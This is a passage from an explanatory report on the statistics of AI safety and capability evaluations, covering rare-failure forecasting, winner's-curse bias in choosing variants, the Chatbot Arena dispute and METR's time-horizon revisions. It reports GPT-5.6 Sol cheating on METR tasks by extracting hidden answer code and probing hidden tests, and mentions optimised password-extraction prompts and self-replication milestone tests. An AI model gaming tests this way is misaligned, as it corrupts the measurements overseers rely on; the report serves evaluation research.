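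Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that would benefit from a preference for skilled attacks over larger benchmarks. But the calculations are easy to check, and she says the mathematics is elementary and goes back to the 1983 article. The inputs are weaker than the calculations. Every figure above assumes independent trials, and clustering makes a test more likely to miss real failures. The results also apply only to prompts like those in the test.

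### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

When a test finds no failures, all 520 prompts count the same, although some may have come much closer to causing harm than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one run produces the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a probability of one in a thousand will almost certainly look harmless in a single run, but it is much closer to failure than one with a probability of one in a billion.

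They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in *n* exceeds, so that *Q*(1,000) is roughly the worst to expect among 1,000 prompts. The method converts each probability *q* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *q*), which spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for high scores the share of prompts above *ψ*, written *S*(*ψ*), often follows

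ln *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*

where *a* is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of *n* prompts, they set *S* to 1/*n* and read off the score. In terms of the original probabilities, the line is a power law:

−ln *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−1/|*a*|)

Here *C* is a constant that depends on *a* and *b*. As an invented example, suppose the worst of 900 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, so that −ln *Q* is 13.8, and suppose *a* is −5. Going to 90,000 prompts multiplies 13.8 by 100^(−0.2), or 0.40, which gives 5.5. The forecast probability for the worst prompt is then e^(−5.5), or about 0.4%, roughly 4,000 times the probability for the worst of the 900 prompts.

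Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each one, then divided these into small evaluation sets and much larger sets that stood in for deployment. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of 10 of the actual worst probability in 86% of the misuse cases, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried.

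One order of magnitude is a generous target, since it counts a forecast of 1% as a success when the truth is 10%. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% success rate, the 28% that missed the target must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The errors were more often cautious, as the method underestimated the worst probability 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time.

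Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a particular recipe for chlorine gas, because a single pass through the model can calculate it. But a model can word the same instructions in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telling keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were much higher than in the other experiments, so the errors could not be as large.

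The worst prompt's probability also differs from the harm rate, which is an average over prompts. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful output across a large deployment could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce one. For example, a million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million probability would give one harmful output on average. Their method can also forecast this total risk, and its forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

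#### Where the forecasts fail

The method assumes that deployment prompts come from the same source as test prompts, and that the line stays straight far beyond the ten points that define it. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would have cost too much.

A later test gave worse results, even though it forecast over a much shorter range. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 put the worst prompt's probability about 60 times too low (1.8 orders of magnitude).

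Schwarzer and Niekum separate the forecast error into parts. Random variation in the top scores tends to push the forecast too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The forecast will be too low if the true tail curves upwards instead of following a straight line, or if deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that was missing from the test.

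They built an experiment around such a rare kind of prompt. They told a model to keep a password secret and tried to extract it with a set of prompts, 0.32% of which they had optimised to break that model. By the formula for a clean result, a test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of including none of the optimised ones. The top scores then come only from ordinary prompts, and a curve fitted to them can't show how the model responds to the optimised ones. This seems to be the most serious weakness of the approach, because a new jailbreak is that kind of prompt.

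They propose training the model until the forecast fits it. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error about sixtyfold and made leaks much rarer. They warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

#### Measuring the small probabilities directly

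Another weakness of the original method is that it uses a fixed sentence as a substitute for harm. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They first ran the 313 StrongREJECT requests 10,000 times each on five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but over 10,000 runs per request it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

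Running every prompt 10,000 times is impractical in routine testing, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers far more often, then sample from that version. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's probability. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's harm probability. The method matched brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the runs, and could measure probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 runs. At that probability, ordinary sampling would find no harmful answers in 500 runs about 95% of the time.

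The estimates also varied greatly with a prompt's wording. The model Phi-4 had a harm probability of about one in a million for a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for a paraphrase that asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". A developer who measures only the first wording, however precisely, could underestimate the risk to users by five orders of magnitude.

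Angell and colleagues used their estimates to forecast the worst case on unseen prompts and found a close match. The test was fairly easy because they split 7,725 paraphrases at random, 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. The forecast had to cover only about twice as many prompts as it was based on, and paraphrases of the same request could fall on both sides of the split. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which most outside auditors don't have, and the estimate leaves out any harm the scorer fails to detect.

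Other estimators can fail by returning zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It reports that an existing method, which searches for dangerous inputs, often finds none for the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero. That estimate would make the margin look as wide as the limit allows, only because the search failed. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid building an unsafe model. They sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards partly written answers that seem to be heading for harm.

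### Clean results for agents that work in steps

Some of the most serious risks involve an AI agent completing a long task, such as setting up a copy of itself on a rented server. Complete successes are too rare to count, so testers often divide the task into milestones, start the agent at the beginning of each one and see whether it reaches the end. A clean result then means the agent failed every run at every milestone.

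*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, October 2026) works out what such a result implies about an agent that can keep trying. The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. Suppose the agent must pass *k* milestones, each attempt at a milestone succeeds with small probability *p*, and the agent makes *B* attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs *k* successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is roughly *Bp*^*k*. If it keeps every milestone it has passed, it still needs *k* successes, but not in a row, and the chance is roughly (*Bp*)^*k*/*k*!. This chance grows with *B*^*k* rather than *B*, so extra attempts help the agent far more when it keeps its progress.

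Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to results published in 2024, in which Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones. Each model failed all ten runs at every milestone, for a total of 40 failures per model. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask, at 97.5% confidence, how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. The worst case is close to one in which all four milestones have the same success probability. The zero-failure formula gives the highest plausible value of that probability as 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or 8.8%.

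If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing within *B* attempts is at most (*B* − 3) × 0.088⁴, which stays under 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation extends that to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total. Its chance of finishing is then about 0.8% with 10 attempts and 1.2% with 11, so the same 40 failures are enough to certify only 10 attempts.

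A developer who wrongly assumed that failures erase progress would overstate the number of safe attempts more than sixteenfold. Real agents may often keep progress, for instance through saved files, working accounts or stolen passwords. If checkpoints save only part of the work, the number of safe attempts falls between the values for losing all progress and losing none.

The gap widens with more attempts. To certify a four-milestone task at a risk of one in 10,000 over a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 failed runs if every failure erased all progress, and about 16 million if the agent kept its progress. No realistic budget would cover the second number. Kaur reaches a similar conclusion about very rare harms, but the difficulty here comes from the agent keeping its progress between attempts rather than from a low harm rate on each prompt.

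All these guarantees assume that at every milestone, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of success in deployment is no higher than in the test. The paper calls this the transport assumption. A clean result can't confirm it. The agent might learn from its failures or find a route that skips a milestone, or its successes might share a cause. Suppose that one campaign in 100 happens to use a setup in which every step works, and that every step fails in the others. Testing each milestone separately in a fresh setup would show a 1% success rate. Multiplying the rates for two milestones would suggest a 1-in-10,000 chance of passing both, but the real chance would be 1 in 100.

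A 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, cited by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, reported that estimates built from milestones can be lower than the agent's actual success rate on the whole task. A clean result on prepared milestones is therefore safer to use alongside some runs of the complete task.

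## Choosing the best result from many

An exact upper bound is valid only if the developer chose the model before seeing its results. Developers often test many versions and release the one that did best, which exposes them to the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

### Why the lowest harm rate is too low

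A variant's observed harm rate is its true rate plus an error due to chance. If the developer picks the variant before seeing any results, that error averages zero. A developer who picks the variant with the lowest observed rate tends to pick one whose error is negative, so the observed rate understates the true rate on average. If all the variants are equally harmful, chance alone determines which one is picked.

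Suppose the developer in the running example got its 2 harmful outputs in 520 by testing ten variants of a safeguard, such as ten settings of a filter, and reporting the best. Suppose also that every variant has a true harm rate of 1.2%, so none of them meets the 1% limit. Each gives 6.24 harmful outputs on average. If the ten results are independent, the lowest count is *j* or more with probability P(*X* ≥ *j*)^10, where *X* is the count for a single variant. Adding up these probabilities gives the average lowest count:

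E(lowest count) = Σ (from *j* = 1 to 520) P(*X* ≥ *j*)^10 ≈ 2.75

This is a harm rate of 0.53%. On average, the developer would report a margin of +0.47 percentage points for a safeguard whose true margin is −0.20, an overstatement of 0.67 points. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of variants.

| Variants tested, all with a true rate of 1.2% | Average lowest count | Chance that the lowest count is 2 or less | Chance that the best variant looks safe (5 or less) | Chance that it passes the exact 95% bound (0 or 1) |
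|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 (1.20%) | 5% | 41% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 3.5 (0.68%) | 23% | 93% | 7% |
| 10 | 2.75 (0.53%) | 41% | 99.5% | 13% |
| 27 | 1.9 (0.37%) | 76% | almost 100% | 31% |

A count of 2 would be surprising from one variant with this harm rate but is ordinary for the best of ten. The exact bound is more robust than the raw score but also fails when only the best result is reported. If every variant had a true rate of exactly 1%, reporting the best of ten instead of testing one would raise the chance of passing by luck from 3.4% to 29%.

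Choosing the best of many results can overstate a safety margin even when nobody planned a search. A developer who keeps adjusting a safeguard until the observed failure rate falls below 1% will need only two or three attempts on average, even if every version has a true failure rate of 1.2%.

The bias is largest when the candidates are nearly equal. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulated testing two models on 500 tasks. When the models' true scores were 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score was 1.23 percentage points too high on average, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the true scores were 50% and 60%, the bias was less than 0.01 points, because the better model almost always won. Choosing the best variant is therefore sensible and may find a safer one, but it is a mistake to use the winning score as an estimate of the true harm rate.

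### Correlated variants and larger tests

Variants of one model usually share much of their luck. If the 520 prompts happen to be easy for one variant to refuse, they are probably easy for its siblings too. An error shared by all the variants can still make the whole set look safer than it is, but it can't help one variant beat another, so selection exploits only the part that differs. If each pair of scores has correlation *ρ* and the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the average overstatement from choosing the best of *k* equally harmful variants is

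overstatement ≈ *e*ₖ × √(1 − *ρ*) × √(*θ*(1 − *θ*)/*n*)

Here *e*ₖ is the average maximum of *k* independent draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so each extra variant adds less than the one before. In the running example, with ten independent variants, the formula gives 0.73 points, slightly more than the exact 0.67. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the formula's result to 0.52 points, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 0.23.

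The overstatement is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. With 5,200 prompts instead of 520, it would be 0.23 points even if the variants were independent.

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that 27 correlated variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries, depending on the assumed correlation.

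The correlation between versions is easy to get wrong. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has about 14,000 general-knowledge questions, and GSM8K, which has about 1,300 maths problems. The correlation was 0.90 when calculated over all the questions together. But leaderboards of this kind weight the benchmarks equally, so GSM8K, with its larger sampling error, contributed 91% of the variance in the overall score. The versions' results were much less alike on GSM8K, and the correlation between overall scores was only 0.46. This rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the randomly sampled units.

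The correlation between variants' scores also depends on how the developer makes the variants. In five sets of models fine-tuned on example answers, the typical correlation between overall scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.58. It was 0.81 in a set trained on preferences between answers, a method that changed the model less. None of these scores came from a harm test, so a developer comparing safeguards would have to measure the correlation in its own results.

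### Where developers select

Training produces many checkpoints, or saved copies of the model at different stages, and the developer has to choose which one to release. Safeguards add further choices, such as how strictly to filter requests. A developer who tries four filter settings on each of five checkpoints is choosing among 20 candidates, even if the final report describes only the last comparison.

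The wording of the system's instructions is another choice, and software can now search through many versions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, used two search methods to find better instructions for eleven open models on maths and law questions, then scored the shortlisted instructions on a separate set of questions. The best score on that set averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method.

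Some of that gap probably isn't due to luck. The reference is a weighted average over the shortlist, and the weights are nearly even. A prompt scoring 10 points higher than another counts only about 1.1 times as much, so a prompt that really was better than the rest would also appear biased upwards. Zhang and colleagues also repeatedly chose the best prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half. The best scores on the full set were 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than these scores in all four combinations of subject and search method, and this difference is probably closer to the contribution of luck.

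Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. Suppose a developer runs five similar harm tests of 520 prompts each on one model with a true rate of 1.2%. If it publishes only the lowest result, the published rate will average 0.68%. The calculation is the same as in the second row of the table, but with five tests of one model instead of one test of five variants.

In all these cases, the selection is hard to detect if the other results stay unpublished. A reader who sees 2 harmful outputs in 520 can calculate an upper bound but can't tell whether the count came from the only test or from the best of 27.

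### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of unpublished variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry statistical model turns the votes into a rating for each AI model, on the assumption that each rating comes from an unbiased sample of comparisons.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, searched data they collected from the site between January and March 2025 for unreleased models being tested. They found 27 from Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included the site's separate leaderboard for image models. They found none from academic laboratories. Developers could test many variants privately and publish the rating of only the one they released.

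Singh and colleagues couldn't see the ratings of Meta's private models, so they estimated the effect in other ways, including a simulation. They describe its results inconsistently. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20.

They also submitted two identical copies of their model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

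LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the size of the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated that testing 50 variants would add only about 11 points once the model had 3,000 votes, and that even this gain would disappear as new votes came in. It added that any developer could test privately, under a policy public since March 2024, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

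LMArena's objection to the simulation is reasonable, because the simulation's result depends heavily on how much the variants' ratings vary. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, and a rating isn't overstated to the extent that it is higher because the published model is better.

LMArena's reply about identical copies is weaker. It pointed out that the two ratings had overlapping confidence intervals and so differed by no more than expected noise, but that noise produces the winner's curse. The intervals extended about 20 points either way. If they were 95% intervals, publishing the better of two identical copies would raise the published rating by about 6 points on average.

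New votes reduce the bias from picking the best variant, but they don't remove it at once. If a developer selects a variant after its first 2,000 votes and it then receives another 2,000, about half of the error due to luck remains in the combined score. LMArena promised to mark a rating as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes after release, if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. A fixed benchmark of 520 prompts gets no new data, so the bias stays in the published score until someone runs another test.

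In an earlier response, LMArena said it published only the rating of the model that a developer released. Simon Willison objected on his blog that this skipped the most interesting point, that developers could submit dozens of models and publish only the best. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since most of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard.

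### Estimating the bias by resampling

When the results of all the candidates are available, a statistician can estimate how much luck helped the winner. Xu and colleagues do this with the *m*-out-of-*N* bootstrap. They start with a table that records how every model did on each of *N* tasks. They draw *m* tasks at random, with replacement, where *m* is smaller than *N*, and find which model wins on them. Then they subtract that model's score on all *N* tasks from its score on the *m* tasks. Repeating this *B* times gives the correction for first place:

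correction = √(*m*/*N*) × (1/*B*) × Σ (from *b* = 1 to *B*) (winner's score in draw *b* − its score on all *N* tasks)

The square root is needed because scores on fewer tasks are noisier, so luck inflates the top score in a small draw more than the top score on the full benchmark. Each draw includes every model's results on the chosen tasks, so the method accounts for correlation between models without having to estimate it.

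An ordinary bootstrap would draw *N* tasks each time. This works poorly when models have close scores, because it treats the observed gaps between them as real when they are partly noise. A model that leads by luck keeps coming out ahead in the draws, so the correction is too small. Drawing fewer tasks adds enough noise to swamp those gaps, but drawing too few also hides real differences and makes the correction too large. Xu and colleagues set the number of tasks drawn, *m*, to *N*^0.9, which is 268 when *N* is 500.

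Across 14 benchmarks of programming, customer service, instruction following and other skills, the method's corrections for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a test of only 50 tasks. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders tied at 79.2%, so each received the average correction for the first two places, 0.90 points. The correction for first place alone was 1.12 points.

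The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those gains were smaller than 0.90 points, the correction Xu and colleagues calculated for choosing the best result from many. They used a February 2026 snapshot of 173 models, so the correction may not be right for earlier records set against fewer competitors. The comparison still suggests that many of the gains were too small to show real progress.

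The method was checked by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, ranking the models on one half and scoring the winner on the other. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18, but on the 50-task benchmark it was still 3.22 points, down from 7.83. On a test of telephone-company customer service, the original error was 0.22 points, and the correction overshot by 0.41.

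These are all capability leaderboards, where choosing the highest score makes a model look more capable than it is and so would understate a safety margin. A developer who chooses the lowest harm rate from several results overstates the margin for the same statistical reason.

The correction may not carry over directly to harm rates. Its justification assumes the errors roughly follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for a count of 2 in 520. A developer who wants to use it for rare harms should first test it on simulated results with known harm rates.

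### What each remedy needs to know

Besides resampling, a developer can use a stricter statistical test, hold back some prompts to confirm the result, or publish every result. These remedies require different information.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap correction | Results on each prompt for every variant, including the losers | Variants missing from the data |
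| Correction for multiple comparisons | The number of variants and, for a less strict test, their correlation | Variants the developer didn't count |
| Sample splitting | Prompts that played no part in the choice | Errors that affect both sets of prompts |
| Full disclosure | Every variant tried and its result | Tests that the developer didn't disclose |

The bootstrap gives a better estimate of the winner's score, but it doesn't show at a stated confidence level that the score meets a limit. It also corrects only for selection among the models in the table. Xu and colleagues used public results, so their correction would not account for a developer choosing which of 27 private variants to submit.

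#### Correcting for multiple comparisons

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of variants. With ten variants, each must pass at 99.5% confidence instead of 95%, which keeps the chance that any unsafe variant passes below 5%. For 2 harmful outputs in 520, the upper bound rises from 1.21% to 1.77%. With no harmful outputs, it would still be 1.01%, just above the 1% limit. To certify the best of ten variants, the developer would need 528 prompts with no harmful outputs, compared with about 300 for a variant chosen in advance.

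Bonferroni's correction is valid no matter how the variants are correlated, but it can be much too strict if they are very similar. Šidák's correction replaces *α*/*k* with 1 − (1 − *α*)^(1/*k*), which is exact for independent tests and almost equal to *α*/*k* here. Dunnett's method, designed for comparing several treatments with one control, accounts for the correlation and so can set a less strict threshold.

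Outside auditors may not know how many variants were tested or how correlated they are. Yang and Chen calculate, for each assumed correlation, how many hidden variants there could be before a claim fails. They used this method on the Open LLM Leaderboard to check whether each model was really better than the next-lower-ranked model from another developer. Only 3 of 394 such claims passed an ordinary significance test, so the other 391 failed even without a correction for hidden selection.

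The top-ranked model's lead was one of the three. Under Bonferroni's correction, the claim would hold if the model's developer had tried up to 11 variants. For it to hold with 27 variants, every pair would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates. Yang and Chen don't claim to know how many variants the developer tried.

A safety margin is simpler than a leaderboard lead in one way, because it is measured against a fixed limit. Every variant's lead on a leaderboard depends on the same rival's score, so a lucky or unlucky result for the rival shifts all the leads together. With a fixed limit, only the correlation between the variants' own scores matters.

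#### Sample splitting

A developer can instead use some of the prompts to choose the variant and the rest to measure its harm rate. The second set had no influence on the choice, so the winner's luck on the first set doesn't affect the measurement. In the running example, whichever of the ten variants won would average 1.2% on the second set. The developer doesn't need to know how many variants there were or how they were correlated, provided that only the winner is tested on the second set, and only once.

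Choosing a variant on some prompts and testing it on others leaves a smaller sample for the final measurement. If the developer splits the 520 prompts in half, even zero harmful outputs on the second 260 gives an upper bound of 1.15%, which is above the limit. Using 220 prompts to choose and 300 to confirm would meet the limit, but only if the chosen variant produced no harmful outputs on the 300.

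Repeating the split many times and averaging the results makes the estimate depend less on one lucky split. Xu and colleagues compared a correction of this kind with their own on 100 simulated benchmarks with known true scores. The table gives the remaining bias in the winner's score and the root mean squared error, which reflects both bias and random variation.

| Correction | Average remaining bias | Root mean squared error |
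|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| *m*-out-of-*N* bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Repeated sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| Empirical Bayes, which pulls all scores towards a common average | 1.10 | 1.75 |

Sample splitting removed almost all of the bias, but its corrections varied more between benchmarks, so the *m*-out-of-*N* bootstrap was slightly more accurate overall. For a safety claim, a separate set of confirming prompts still seems preferable where the developer can obtain one, because it allows an ordinary exact bound on the chosen variant and works for rare harms.

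Splitting the data doesn't help if the measurement is biased. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines studies that use a predictive model to estimate how well a new policy would work. It simulates assigning refugees to cities, using data designed so that no policy could improve employment over random assignment. The usual evaluation still showed gains of around 60%.

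Evaluating the policy with a second predictive model trained on separate data doesn't guarantee a fair result, because both models can make the same systematic errors, and the search for a good policy favours choices that those errors make look good. An automated scorer could cause the same problem in a harm test. If it misses harmful answers written in a certain style, choosing the variant with the lowest harm rate will favour variants that answer in that style. The scorer will also miss those answers on the prompts used to confirm the result.

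#### Publishing every result

Disclosing the results of all ten variants would make the problem in the running case obvious. Readers would see about 62 harmful outputs in 5,200 runs, an average rate of 1.2%, and could apply whichever correction they preferred.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Chatbot Arena permanently publish the scores of all private variants and limit how many a developer can test at once, for example to three. Yang and Chen want leaderboards to ask developers for the number of candidates and a record showing that they fixed the set before seeing any benchmark results. They note that a declared number doesn't prove that the developer fixed the set in advance. If a developer uses one round's results to design the next round's variants, Yang and Chen's calculation no longer applies, even if the count is correct.

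## Changing the benchmark, the scoring or the limit after a result

A developer with one model and one benchmark can still end up choosing between results by changing part of the test after seeing the first score. Suppose the model in the running example had first given 6 harmful outputs in 520, or 1.15%, just over the 1% limit. Revising the items, the scoring rule, the analysis or the limit could turn this into a pass.

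| What the developer revises | Example | New harm rate | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Removes 40 prompts as ambiguous, including 4 that drew harmful outputs | 0.42% (2 in 480) | +0.58 points |
| Scoring rule | Stops counting 4 partial answers as harmful | 0.38% (2 in 520) | +0.62 points |
| Analysis | Cuts the weight of one category, with 52 prompts and 4 of the harmful outputs, from 10% to 1% because users rarely send such requests | 0.50% | +0.50 points |
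| Limit | Raises it from 1% to 1.5% | 1.15% | +0.35 points |

The model is the same in every row. Any of these changes could be right, since benchmarks do contain ambiguous prompts and a first guess at a limit may be too strict. But removing or reweighting prompts changes the population the benchmark represents, so the new figure may measure something different from the old one. Raising the limit increases the margin without any new evidence about the model.

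### How an honest correction biases the margin

Suppose the developer rereads the 6 outputs that the scorer marked as harmful and finds that 4 are harmless, for instance because the model repeated a dangerous request while refusing it. Removing those 4 labels is correct. But nobody rereads the 514 outputs marked as safe, and 5 of them are in fact harmful. The true count is 7, which gives three possible results:

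- First count: 7 − 5 missed + 4 false alarms = 6 (1.15%)
- After rechecking only the "harmful" labels: 7 − 5 missed = 2 (0.38%)
- After rechecking everything: 7 (1.35%)

The first count was nearly right because the two kinds of error almost cancelled out. Correcting only one kind increased the overstatement from 0.19 to 0.96 percentage points and changed a correct fail to a false certification.

Even a thorough check can cause the same bias if the developer runs it only after a bad result. Suppose the true count is 6 and a bug in the scoring program is equally likely to add 3 or subtract 3. With no checks, the developer would report 9 or 3, for an average of 6. If the developer looks for bugs only when the model fails, the 9 is corrected to 6 but the 3 stays. The average reported count is then 4.5, or 0.87%, although every correction was accurate. This can happen without any intent to mislead,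 because an unexpected failure is a natural reason to look for a bug and people tend to stop looking once a model passes.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models can work on their own, has revised the time horizon, a widely used capability score, twice in 2026 and published enough detail to show the effect of each revision. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. The time horizon measures task difficulty, and the model itself may finish much faster.

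To estimate it, METR gives the model a set of mostly software tasks, several times each, and fits a curve:

P(success) = *σ*(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, *β* is how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and *σ*(*x*) is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. The 80% time horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is always shorter than *h*.

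#### New tasks in January

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, increasing its task set from 170 to 228. It generally removed or changed tasks because they had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that a model could exploit. The number of tasks that take a person 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the others.

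GPT-5's 50% time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one early GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. Under a hypothetical framework with a limit of 8 hours, GPT-5's safety margin would have shrunk from 5 hours 42 minutes to 4 hours 26 minutes. Measured from the top of the 95% interval, it would have shrunk from 3 hours 19 minutes to nothing.

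METR acknowledges that it had no rigid criteria for selecting tasks and that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but it considers the new set an improvement. The estimated doubling time of time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so a developer that uses this trend to schedule its next test would now test sooner.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, which could have changed the scores on its own. To check, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. The intervals overlapped heavily, and three models that METR ran on the new tasks had almost the same time horizons with either software. Most of the January change therefore seems to have come from the tasks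 and chance variation between runs.

#### A corrected curve in March

On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in the analysis. METR explains that the fitting procedure had included a regularization penalty on *β*², which discourages extreme values and made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so the set has few tasks long enough to show where its success rate drops, and a flatter curve crosses the 50% line later. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%.

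The fix lowered measured capability, which widened the apparent safety margin. Under the imaginary 8-hour limit, a model with a 9-hour time horizon could have gone from an hour over the limit to 48 minutes under it without any change in the model. The wider margin is probably closer to the truth, because the old curve was clearly wrong. But the fix also raised 80% time horizons, so a developer whose limit used those would have seen its margin shrink.

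METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring model at the time, the reasonable ones gave 50% time horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5. METR also tried leaving out the public tasks and adjusting for noise in the estimates of how long tasks take people. The table applies the imaginary 8-hour limit to some of these results.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon | Margin under an 8-hour limit |
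|---|---|---|
| Corrected curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min | −3 h 59 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | +22 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | +49 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | +2 h 40 min |

METR warns that the noise adjustment is very uncertain, and the drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. Better results can also lower the estimated time horizon. When METR pretended that Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because its real failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve.

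Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% time horizon, so a developer who wanted a wider margin would have several defensible ways to get one. The results generally stayed within the published confidence intervals, but those intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. They also account only for which tasks and runs were sampled, not for the choice of curve or conventions such as how to average human times. METR notes that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise the average human times by about 25%.

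#### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

The scoring rule made an even larger difference in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests.

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
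|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

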